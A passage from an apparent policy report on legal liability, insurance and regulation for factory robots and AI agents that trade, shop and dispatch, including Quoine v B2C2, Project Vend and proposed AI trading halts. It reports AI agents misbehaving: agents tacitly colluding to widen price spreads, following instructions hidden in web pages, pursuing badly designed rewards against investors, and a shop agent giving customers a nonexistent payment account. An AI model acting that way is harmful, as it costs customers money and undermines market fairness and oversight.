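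Companies other than the original maker can also be liable. A factory that substantially modifies a robot without the maker's involvement, perhaps by retraining the model that detects people, counts as the maker of the modified robot. A software supplier can be liable alongside the company that built the supplier's program into a machine. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer.

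An injured worker has neither the learned model nor its logs, so it is difficult for them to prove that the model is defective. The directive therefore lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has presented a plausible claim. It also requires courts to presume some facts unless the maker disproves them.

| What the worker can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
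| The maker failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

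If a robot hits a crouching worker because its model misclassified the worker as a box, the worker could ask for the saved image and the model's test results. Test results showing that the model often misclassifies crouching people would be strong evidence of a defect. If the maker has deleted the image, the worker may still use the last presumption by showing that a misclassification was likely. The directive does not give a percentage for "likely", so courts in different countries may set different standards.

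The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may exclude this defence. A court may reduce the payment if the worker was partly at fault, as a European court might have done in Holbrook's case, but the employer's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the worker. Where an accident insurer has already compensated the worker, it can take over the claim, so insurers may receive much of the money.

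### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured worker there could not rely on the directive directly against a robot maker, because a directive binds states, not private companies. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that was not enough, the worker might have to seek damages from the state.

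The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume a link between the defendant's fault and what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. The withdrawal matters more to businesses than to injured workers, whom the product directive covers. The proposal would have helped any victim, including a company, and covered any type of loss that national law recognises.

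### A warehouse owner with damaged goods

The product directive does not compensate most businesses. It covers only "natural persons", meaning people and not companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a faulty robot sets fire to a warehouse, the owner cannot use the directive to recover the cost of the building, the stock or the other robots. A neighbour whose house burns down can claim under the directive, as can a worker whose own phone is destroyed.

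When an autonomous system damages its owner's property, the owner's main claim is under its contract with the supplier. That contract often limits the supplier's liability to the price of the equipment and excludes lost profits. Suppose a €300,000 robot system causes €2 million of damage to stock and €5 million in lost sales. With such a clause, the owner recovers at most €300,000 from the supplier. Recovering the rest depends on the owner's property insurance and on business interruption cover, which replaces income lost while the site is closed. The property insurer can take over the owner's claim against the supplier, but the same limit applies.

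American courts reach a similar result even without such a clause. Under the economic loss rule, a business that buys a defective machine generally cannot use product liability law to recover for damage to the machine itself or for lost profits. The courts reason that two companies can negotiate over these risks in advance. This reasoning is fair for a large retailer but less so for a small warehouse that has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

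Trucks often carry goods that belong to someone other than the haulier. An international treaty on road freight, the CMR Convention, makes the haulier liable for goods lost or damaged on the way, usually without proof of carelessness. The haulier cannot avoid liability by blaming a defect in its vehicle, and a software fault in a driverless truck arguably counts as such a defect. The treaty normally limits payment to 8.33 units of the International Monetary Fund's accounting currency per kilogram, or about €10. If a truck destroys 500 kg of phones worth €1 million, the haulier owes their owner only about €5,000, unless it was guilty of wilful misconduct or the owner paid extra to declare a higher value. Owners of expensive goods therefore buy their own cargo insurance.

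### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

The product directive also does not cover a trading loss without injury or physical damage, which lawyers call pure economic loss. Whether the firm can recover the loss depends on its contracts, and in particular on whether it can undo the trade. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading judgment on trades that two programs execute at an absurd price.

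Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market liquid. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that produced these orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped quoting for the ether–bitcoin pair. Over the next six days, other traders used up the orders that remained.

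B2C2, another trading firm, had a program that calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be too few orders to do this, so he had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to flag two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer able to cover their debts. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

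Quoine's contract with its users said a filled order was "irreversible". A risk statement on its website said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found this was not part of the contract. Quoine then argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

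Nobody at either firm knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges chose the programmer's and asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep his program running and protect his firm in unexpected conditions. He had even lowered the fallback price twice. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the terms of a trade. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

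Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He pointed out that any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody else had yet relied on the trades, so reversing them would have been easy.

Mance's approach gives the fairer result in this case, because B2C2 received about 250 times the normal price without any skill on its part. The majority's approach is more predictable, which matters to a trader who may already have resold what it bought. An exchange can achieve both fairness and predictability by publishing a clear cancellation rule in advance, as US share exchanges did after the flash crash. Quoine could have avoided the dispute by putting its warning about aberrant prices in the contract.

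The majority's test is harder to apply to a learned model. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers programs that are not deterministic. Suppose a model learns during training to profit by quoting extreme prices whenever a rival's data feed fails. If nobody at the firm intended or foresaw this, the programmer's state of mind would give the court no reason to cancel the trades.

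But the majority also considered what the programmer, or anyone running the program, learned before a trade. If the head of a trading desk discovers on Monday that the profits come from a rival's broken feed and leaves the model running to collect more, Tuesday's trades are open to challenge. Refusing to read the logs would not necessarily help, because the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

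### Contracts, fines and personal accountability

Exchanges and brokers also use contracts to limit what they owe when their own systems fail. Software faults disrupted Facebook's first day of trading on Nasdaq in May 2012. UBS alone reported a loss of about $350 million, while Nasdaq's compensation plan for all its members came to $62 million. A client may fare better when a broker's program mishandles an order, since the broker will often correct the trade at its own expense to keep the client. If the broker refuses, the client usually has to show negligence or a breach of contract. That is harder when the client's own AI agent gave the instruction, because the broker's terms may treat the instruction as the client's.

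Regulatory fines rarely compensate anyone. The £61.6 million that Citigroup paid in fines for its 2022 error did not go to investors who had sold shares at the depressed prices. Because fines are meant to deter, the FCA forbids the firms it regulates from insuring against its penalties.

A company's fine comes out of its shareholders' money, so the UK also holds individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify each year that the people who approve or monitor their trading algorithms are fit for the job.

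The best precedent for holding a manager personally responsible for a technical failure is TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the main supplier was ready, although he had not written any of the faulty software. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves a trading model needs evidence that someone tested it and that its limits work, but does not need to understand every calculation in it.

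What counts as reasonable steps for AI is still unclear. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. Until the FCA does, cautious managers have a reason to keep records of their decisions, and perhaps to avoid models they cannot explain.

### How insurers have responded

Most existing policies did not mention AI, so whether they covered an AI error depended on their general wording. Insurers began to change this in 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, removing cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.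 In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time.

If a factory robot uses a conventional model that mistakes a worker for a box, an exclusion for generative AI should not affect the claim, because the model classifies images and does not create content. The exclusion might apply if a language model planned the robot's movements. An exclusion for all AI could remove cover in both cases.

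| Loss | Insurance that usually pays | Effect of an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures an American employee | The employer's workers' compensation policy | None, because state law fixes the benefits |
| A robot injures someone who then sues its maker | The maker's liability policy | May leave the maker to pay |
| A robot starts a warehouse fire | The owner's property policy | Usually none, unless the policy excludes fires that software causes |
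| A program's error leads a client to sue a broker | The broker's professional liability policy | A broad exclusion may leave the broker to pay |
| A trading firm loses its own money | Usually none | None |

An exclusion does not cancel the maker's liability. If the maker cannot pay, the victim may win in court and still receive little.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same error at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 warehouses, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €10 million every year. If all the warehouses use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it causes accidents at all of them, the average cost is still €10 million a year. But the insurer then pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a year when the flaw causes accidents, which could bankrupt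 it.

Other companies have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, tests AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance to firms whose agents pass. Such tests could make AI safer if they also determine the price of the insurance. But insurers have few claims to learn from so far, and they rely heavily on judgement to set prices.

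### Does liability make firms more careful?

Economists expect a firm to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, as long as the firm has to pay for that harm. Suppose a better sensor costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If a death costs the firm $5 million, the sensor saves $45,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If a legal cap reduces that cost to $1 million, the sensor saves only $9,000, and a firm that considers only money will not buy it.

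Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to prevent accidents unless premiums reflect its own record. American workers' compensation premiums do this for larger employers. In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that death rates at work would be about a third higher without workers' compensation. This is strong evidence that employers respond to the cost of accidents, although the figure comes from a statistical model rather than an experiment. Premiums based on an employer's record also give it a reason to discourage workers from claiming.

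Workers' compensation, introduced in the early twentieth century, had mixed effects on workplace deaths. James Chelius, in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), found that deaths involving machinery fell after states adopted it. Price Fishback, in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), found that deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback argues that supervisors could not easily watch miners, who worked far apart, so mine owners found it cheaper to compensate accidents than to prevent them. A fenced robot cell resembles the machinery Chelius studied, because the employer can add a guard. Maintenance in a large automated plant may be more like the mines, because technicians often work alone.

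Making one party pay can also make another less careful. In 1994 Congress ended the liability of small-aircraft makers for most planes over 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. A factory that expects the robot maker to pay for accidents might similarly spend less on maintenance. The comparison is limited because a plant manager, unlike a pilot, mostly risks other people's lives.

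The law put little pressure on Holbrook's employer, the company best placed to prevent the accident. The employer controlled the training and decided how hard to push workers to keep the line running. Apart from its compensation costs, it faced only a small proposed fine, while the integrator faced years in court. Letting workers sue careless employers, as Britain does, would correct this, but it would also bring back the slow and uncertain lawsuits that workers' compensation replaced.

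In trading, firms already bear most of the cost of their own errors. Knight stood to lose everything and still had no automatic cap on its position, which suggests that its managers did not see the danger. Greater liability would not have revealed the old code on their servers. Inspections can reveal such problems before an accident, and there is good evidence that they work in factories. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not chosen. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they found that the inspected sites had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

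## AI agents that trade and place orders, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, companies began to let AI agents spend money, place orders and trade. People instruct these agents in plain language, which leaves many details unspecified. A customer might tell an agent to sell their technology shares if the market turns bad. A conventional program would need an exact condition, such as a 5% fall in a named index. The agent has to decide which index to watch, how far it must fall and which companies count as technology, and it may interpret the same instruction differently a week later.

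An agent chooses its own steps. Before selling, it may search the news, compare prices and check the account balance, and each result affects what it does next. If it takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only about 90% of its tasks correctly, unless it notices and corrects some of its mistakes. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* notes that a language model, unlike a conventional trading algorithm, has no clear rules or formula for what to maximise. An agent may also mistake text on a web page for an instruction, which lets an outsider steer it.

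Many customers may use agents built on the same model. Suppose 10,000 of them each own $5,000 of the same company's shares. A false report of fraud could lead all their agents to sell within a minute, putting $50 million of shares on the market. People also react to false reports, but they read them at different times and often disagree about them. No broker's order limits would stop the selling, because each order is small.

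### Lobstar Wilde

On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X. It instead sent everything it had, which by its own account was worth about a quarter of a million dollars. An OpenAI employee had built the bot, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to an article by the comparison site Finder that Boston 25 News carried.

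The size of the loss is uncertain. The bot's figure is five times its original funding, so much of it was probably unrealized gains, and the recipient may not have been able to sell the coins for that much.

Telling a model to avoid mistakes helps only if it can recognise them in time. A $500 cap on each transfer, enforced by separate software, would have rejected this payment and saved the bot's holdings. Such a cap matters more for cryptocurrency than for shares. An exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken share trade, but a confirmed transfer of coins can usually be recovered only if the recipient agrees.

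### Agent accounts for ordinary investors

Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026. Finder compared their published terms and found that all five leave the customer with the risk of a bad investment decision.

| Service | Limits on the agent | What the customer can check | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separate account that the customer funds | Phone alert for every trade; can disconnect the agent at any time | Customer. Robinhood does not supervise the agents |
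| Public Agents | Agent acts only within the customer's brokerage account | Approves each agent before it starts | Customer, who must verify the instructions |
| SoFi, through Composer | Trading rules that the customer sets in advance | Can test the rules on past prices | Customer |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, caps on capital and trade size, list of permitted assets | Sets the limits | Customer |
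| Coinbase Advisor | Takes no action without approval | Approves each action | Customer, although Coinbase is legally bound to act in their interest |
| Webull MCP Server | Finder found no separate account | Must verify orders and monitor positions | Customer |

Giving the agent a separate account is the simplest protection against its errors. A customer with $50,000 of savings who gives a Robinhood agent $2,000 can lose only that $2,000, provided the agent cannot borrow. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, so an error there could affect all $50,000.

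Coinbase's caps can reduce the loss further, but the customer needs a cap on total spending as well as on the size of each trade. An agent limited to $200 per trade can make the same mistaken purchase ten times and spend $2,000. A trading firm has to add up its child orders for the same reason.

The SoFi service is closer to conventional automation. AI can help write a strategy, but the strategy then follows rules that the customer can read and test. Tests on past prices can still miss situations that have not happened before.

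Phone alerts arrive too late to prevent the first bad trade, but they may help the customer stop the second. Customers have more control if they approve every action, provided there are few enough trades for them to check each one.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), the main American protection for brokerage customers, replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails. It does not cover the loss if an AI agent buys the wrong share and the price falls, because nothing is missing from the account.

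Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. Even if this shows that the agent made an error, the customer bears the loss under Robinhood's terms. However, a broker cannot use its terms to escape its duties under federal securities law. In a June 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC about which duties still apply when a customer's outside agent chooses the trade. Finder had found no public reply when it published its comparison.

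FINRA expects American brokers to supervise AI tools under its existing rules. It warned in its 2026 report that an agent with a badly designed reward could learn to make decisions that harm investors. For example, an agent rewarded for the number of profitable trades could gain $10 on each of nine trades and lose $500 on a tenth, scoring nine out of ten while leaving the customer $410 worse off.

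### Agents that buy, restock and dispatch

There is much less evidence about agents that buy goods or manage deliveries, and most of it comes from companies that sell the technology. Breeden said in her June speech that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and that people still completed the purchases.

In the best-documented field test, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025 (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent chose what to stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees,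 who made up nearly all of its customers.

Anthropic later used newer models and gave the agent better tools, and the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks. It also added a second agent as a manager, which refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many as it refused. A manager built on similar technology may share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shopkeeping agent follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

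Spending caps would not have prevented every problem. Both agents favored a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Agents can also be poor at comparing offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained much more from replying quickly than from offering good quality.

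Companies have had better results with purchasing programs that work within narrow bounds. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart Canada used a chatbot to negotiate with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, according to Harvard Business Review (2022). People had decided in advance which terms the chatbot could offer. The chatbot predates current language models, so the pilot is better evidence for the value of narrow bounds than for the ability of today's agents.

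A company can use an approval limit to let an agent handle routine orders while a buyer checks the expensive ones. If the limit is €500 and 40 of the agent's 1,000 monthly orders exceed it, the buyer reviews only those 40. A mistaken order for 10,000 pallets at €10 each would trigger a review, because it is worth €100,000. But the agent could place 200 orders of €499 each without any review and spend almost as much. The company therefore also needs a monthly spending cap for each supplier and type of product.

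A mistaken purchase is easiest to reverse before the supplier ships the goods. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but businesses have no such general right. Under American law on electronic contracts, two programs can make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. A firm that authorizes an agent to buy must therefore usually rely on the supplier's cancellation terms. It could negotiate a delay between order and confirmation, such as two hours, to give staff time to catch mistaken orders.

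There is less time to correct a dispatch agent's errors. If an agent sends a truck to the wrong depot 150 km away and the instruction is cancelled only on arrival, the round trip wastes 300 km of driving. A sensible first use is checking on missed pickups and proposing new times, because a dispatcher can correct the plan before a truck leaves.

Breeden lists several unsettled questions for consumers, including how people can securely give an agent permission for a series of purchases and who is liable for a mistaken one. An instruction such as "refill my fridge" could be read as permission for a weekly shop or for something far more expensive. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. This prevents some errors, but it may also prevent customers from using an agent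 that works better than their bank's own.

### The dispute over new rules

British regulators long held that they did not need special rules for AI, because existing rules make a firm responsible for its trading whatever technology it uses. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. In May 2024 he warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or make markets more volatile, and that heads of trading would be responsible for them, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But in October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets and would respond if needed, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

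In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe that the financial sector was ready for a major AI incident.

The Bank disagreed with that description. In a letter the committee published in April, Breeden said the Bank was already running simulations and planned to test for herding, in which traders copy each other or react alike, making a market fall worse. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) also reports the Financial Policy Committee's view that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

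In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators around the world, opened a consultation on responsible use of AI and warned that agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to a Reuters report by Seers. By November it had a list of 12 practices in areas including management oversight, testing and incident handling.

On 30 June, Breeden went further than the Bank's earlier position. She said that the regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Seers described the speech as a potential shift in the Bank's approach. Breeden did not propose a specific rule and said only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed".

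The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Six days later the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This extension could be more useful than a new power, because most existing reporting duties don't cover errors that a control catches in time. Its usefulness will depend largely on what counts as significant.

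Few firms let agents act freely, according to an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled.

| Use of agents | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
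| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

These figures cover all kinds of financial work, not only trading, and the firms that took part may not be typical. Still, the figures suggest that the Bank is right about the present. In November, traders also told Risk.net that agentic traders were a long way off, because agents might go rogue and human relationships still matter (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but they also know their market well.

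Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). They could collude without a secret agreement. Suppose two agents quote prices for the same share, buying at $10.01 and selling at $10.03. Each may learn that undercutting the other only reduces its own profit, and both may end up buying at $10.00 and selling at $10.04. Investors then pay twice as much to trade, but the share price hardly moves, so no circuit breaker triggers.

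The Financial Policy Committee also considered deposits in its November assessment. If a million customers each let an agent find the best interest rate for £5,000, £5 billion could leave a bank within an hour of a rival's announcement. Business Quarter reports that the committee was concerned such movements could leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its customer wanted.

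Both sides in the British dispute accept that agents currently have little independence in important financial work, so they disagree mainly about when to act. The drawback of waiting is that rules take a long time to write. RTS 6, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, took effect nearly eight years after the flash crash. But detailed rules based on how a handful of firms use agents today could easily be wrong for the technology in use later.

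Order limits already work on agents inside trading firms. The case for new rules is stronger for agents that ordinary customers connect to their accounts, because the duty to test trading algorithms falls on firms, not their customers. It is also stronger for errors that appear only when many agents act together.

### Do AI traders herd?

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study how agents behave together. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simpler rule-based ones. If both kinds sell together, the cause may be the market's design rather than the language models. The researchers also plan to look for the causes of similar behaviour, put the market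 under stress and test possible remedies.

BIS lists the project as ongoing, so the evidence so far comes from smaller experiments. In one, central bank researchers repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, with language models in place of people. The researchers simulated 32 traders by averaging the answers of four models. Each trader saw what earlier traders had done and received a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad.

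Herding can be rational in this kind of experiment. Suppose an asset will be worth either $100 or nothing, and each signal is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy, and the third receives a signal that the asset is worthless. The third trader knows that each earlier trader had a 95% chance of having a signal, and that traders without one buy and sell equally often. The third trader should still value the asset at about $68, because the two purchases outweigh the bad signal.

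The third trader's best choice depends on the price the dealer sets. If the dealer knows as much about the earlier traders as the third trader does, the price has already risen to about $83, and the third trader should sell. In another version of the experiment, the dealer believes there is only a 14% chance that each trade reflects a signal, so the price has risen to only about $56. The third trader should then ignore the bad news and buy.

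The models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mostly on their own signals. This suggests that AI advice could reduce bubbles in which investors follow the crowd. But the researchers could get the models to follow the crowd when it was profitable by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. This probably matters more for real markets, because most trading firms would give an agent a similar instruction.

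Averaging four models' answers hides errors that only one of them makes, so the experiment does not capture the danger that thousands of customers relying on a single model would all be exposed to the same error. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the 2009 experiment, which could have improved their answers.

Researchers in the euro area's central banking system have studied a different kind of herding, investors rushing to withdraw their money. An investor who leaves a fund early may get the full price, while those who stay bear the cost if the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, so each investor has to guess what the others will do.

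The researchers compared language models with programs that used Q-learning, a method that scores each action and adjusts the score based on the result. The Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. This may be because a program that loses money by staying rarely tries staying again, so it never learns that staying is usually safe. The language models understood the structure of the game but held different beliefs about it, which made their behaviour harder to predict. This evidence suggests that regulators need to know what kind of AI investors use, because a safeguard that suits one kind may not suit the other.

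Lopez-Lira built a more realistic market, with a persistent list of buy and sell orders, partly filled orders and dividends. The models consistently followed the strategies he gave them. This makes an agent more dependable for its owner, but it could be dangerous if many owners give similar instructions. For example, an agent told to sell whenever prices fall will make a crash worse by following that instruction.

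*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models' trading strategies varied less than people's and relied more on an asset's fundamental value. Large bubbles did not form, even when dividends changed or the models had traded before. Similar strategies may help in calm markets but hurt in a crisis, because if all the models misjudge an asset's value in the same way, few will take the other side of the trade.

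None of these experiments can predict how a real market would behave, because real agents will read news, use different instructions and trade with real money against people and conventional programs. Developers also replace their models often, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The experiments are more useful for finding which changes in instructions or market design make herding more likely.

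### How a market-wide halt for AI might work

Existing circuit breakers stop everyone from trading, so an exchange can trigger them without knowing which traders use AI. A halt on AI agents alone would let other investors keep trading, but someone would first have to identify the agents. European trading firms already record which algorithm chose or executed an order. That record does not necessarily show whether the algorithm contains a language model, or whether a person entered an order that an agent had recommended.

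*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, discusses possible controls on payments by AI agents: compulsory registration of the digital wallets they control, caps on the value of their payments, and a power to cut agents off in high-risk situations. A similar register for trading accounts would have to list each agent's owner, model and permissions. Owners might avoid registering if a regulator could then stop their agents in a crash while their competitors kept trading.

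Even a perfect register would not show whether a halt would help. Suppose sellers offer 10,000 shares of a company and buyers want only 6,000, so 4,000 have no buyer.

| Orders from AI agents | Left after a halt for AI | Shares without a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 7,000, buy 4,000 | Sell 3,000, buy 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sell 3,000, buy 5,000 | Sell 7,000, buy 1,000 | 6,000 |

Halting the agents relieves selling pressure if they are causing most of it. But if they are doing most of the buying, a halt worsens the shortage of buyers, much as firms' automatic stops did in the flash crash. Whoever orders a halt would therefore need up-to-date information on whether the agents are mostly buying or selling.

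It is also unclear who should give the order to stop. An exchange can act within seconds but can monitor only its own market. A regulator can monitor more markets, but if its officials had needed ten minutes to agree, they would have missed the steepest fall in the 2010 flash crash. The company that supplies the model could cut off all of its users at once, but it may not know which of them are trading, and it could also shut down systems in hospitals or warehouses. Bank Underground suggests that a central bank's remit could include controls for situations that threaten financial stability, but a British order would not stop an agent that trades in New York.

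An automatic trigger would be faster and would spare officials a difficult decision. The simplest trigger is a fall in price, but that cannot distinguish faulty agents from investors reacting to real bad news. Regulators could instead measure how similarly the agents are trading. They would have to decide how much similarity is dangerous, since thousands of agents may correctly sell a company's shares when it goes bankrupt.

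Positions that are already open when an agent is halted may be the hardest problem. For example, an agent might use a $5,000 deposit to hold $50,000 of share futures that it is due to sell before the evening. If a halt stops the agent before the sale and the price falls by 6%, the customer loses $3,000 and may have to add money at once to keep the position. The customer may never have placed a futures order personally. A halt may also come after an agent has sold one investment but before it has bought the replacement.

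Regulators could let agents reduce their positions but not increase them. This would protect a single customer, but it would deepen a fall in prices if thousands of agents sold at the same time. Regulators could also hand control to the customers, which would work only if the customers were available and knew what their agents had been doing. A third option is to require each agent to have a plan for its open positions before it may trade, with limits on how quickly it can sell. The agent's broker would have to be able to carry out the plan without the model, in case the model has failed.

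Restarting the agents would need similar care, because the selling may resume if they all come back at the same moment, read the same news and use the same model. An exchange could hold an auction first and then readmit the agents in small groups, starting with low limits on their orders.
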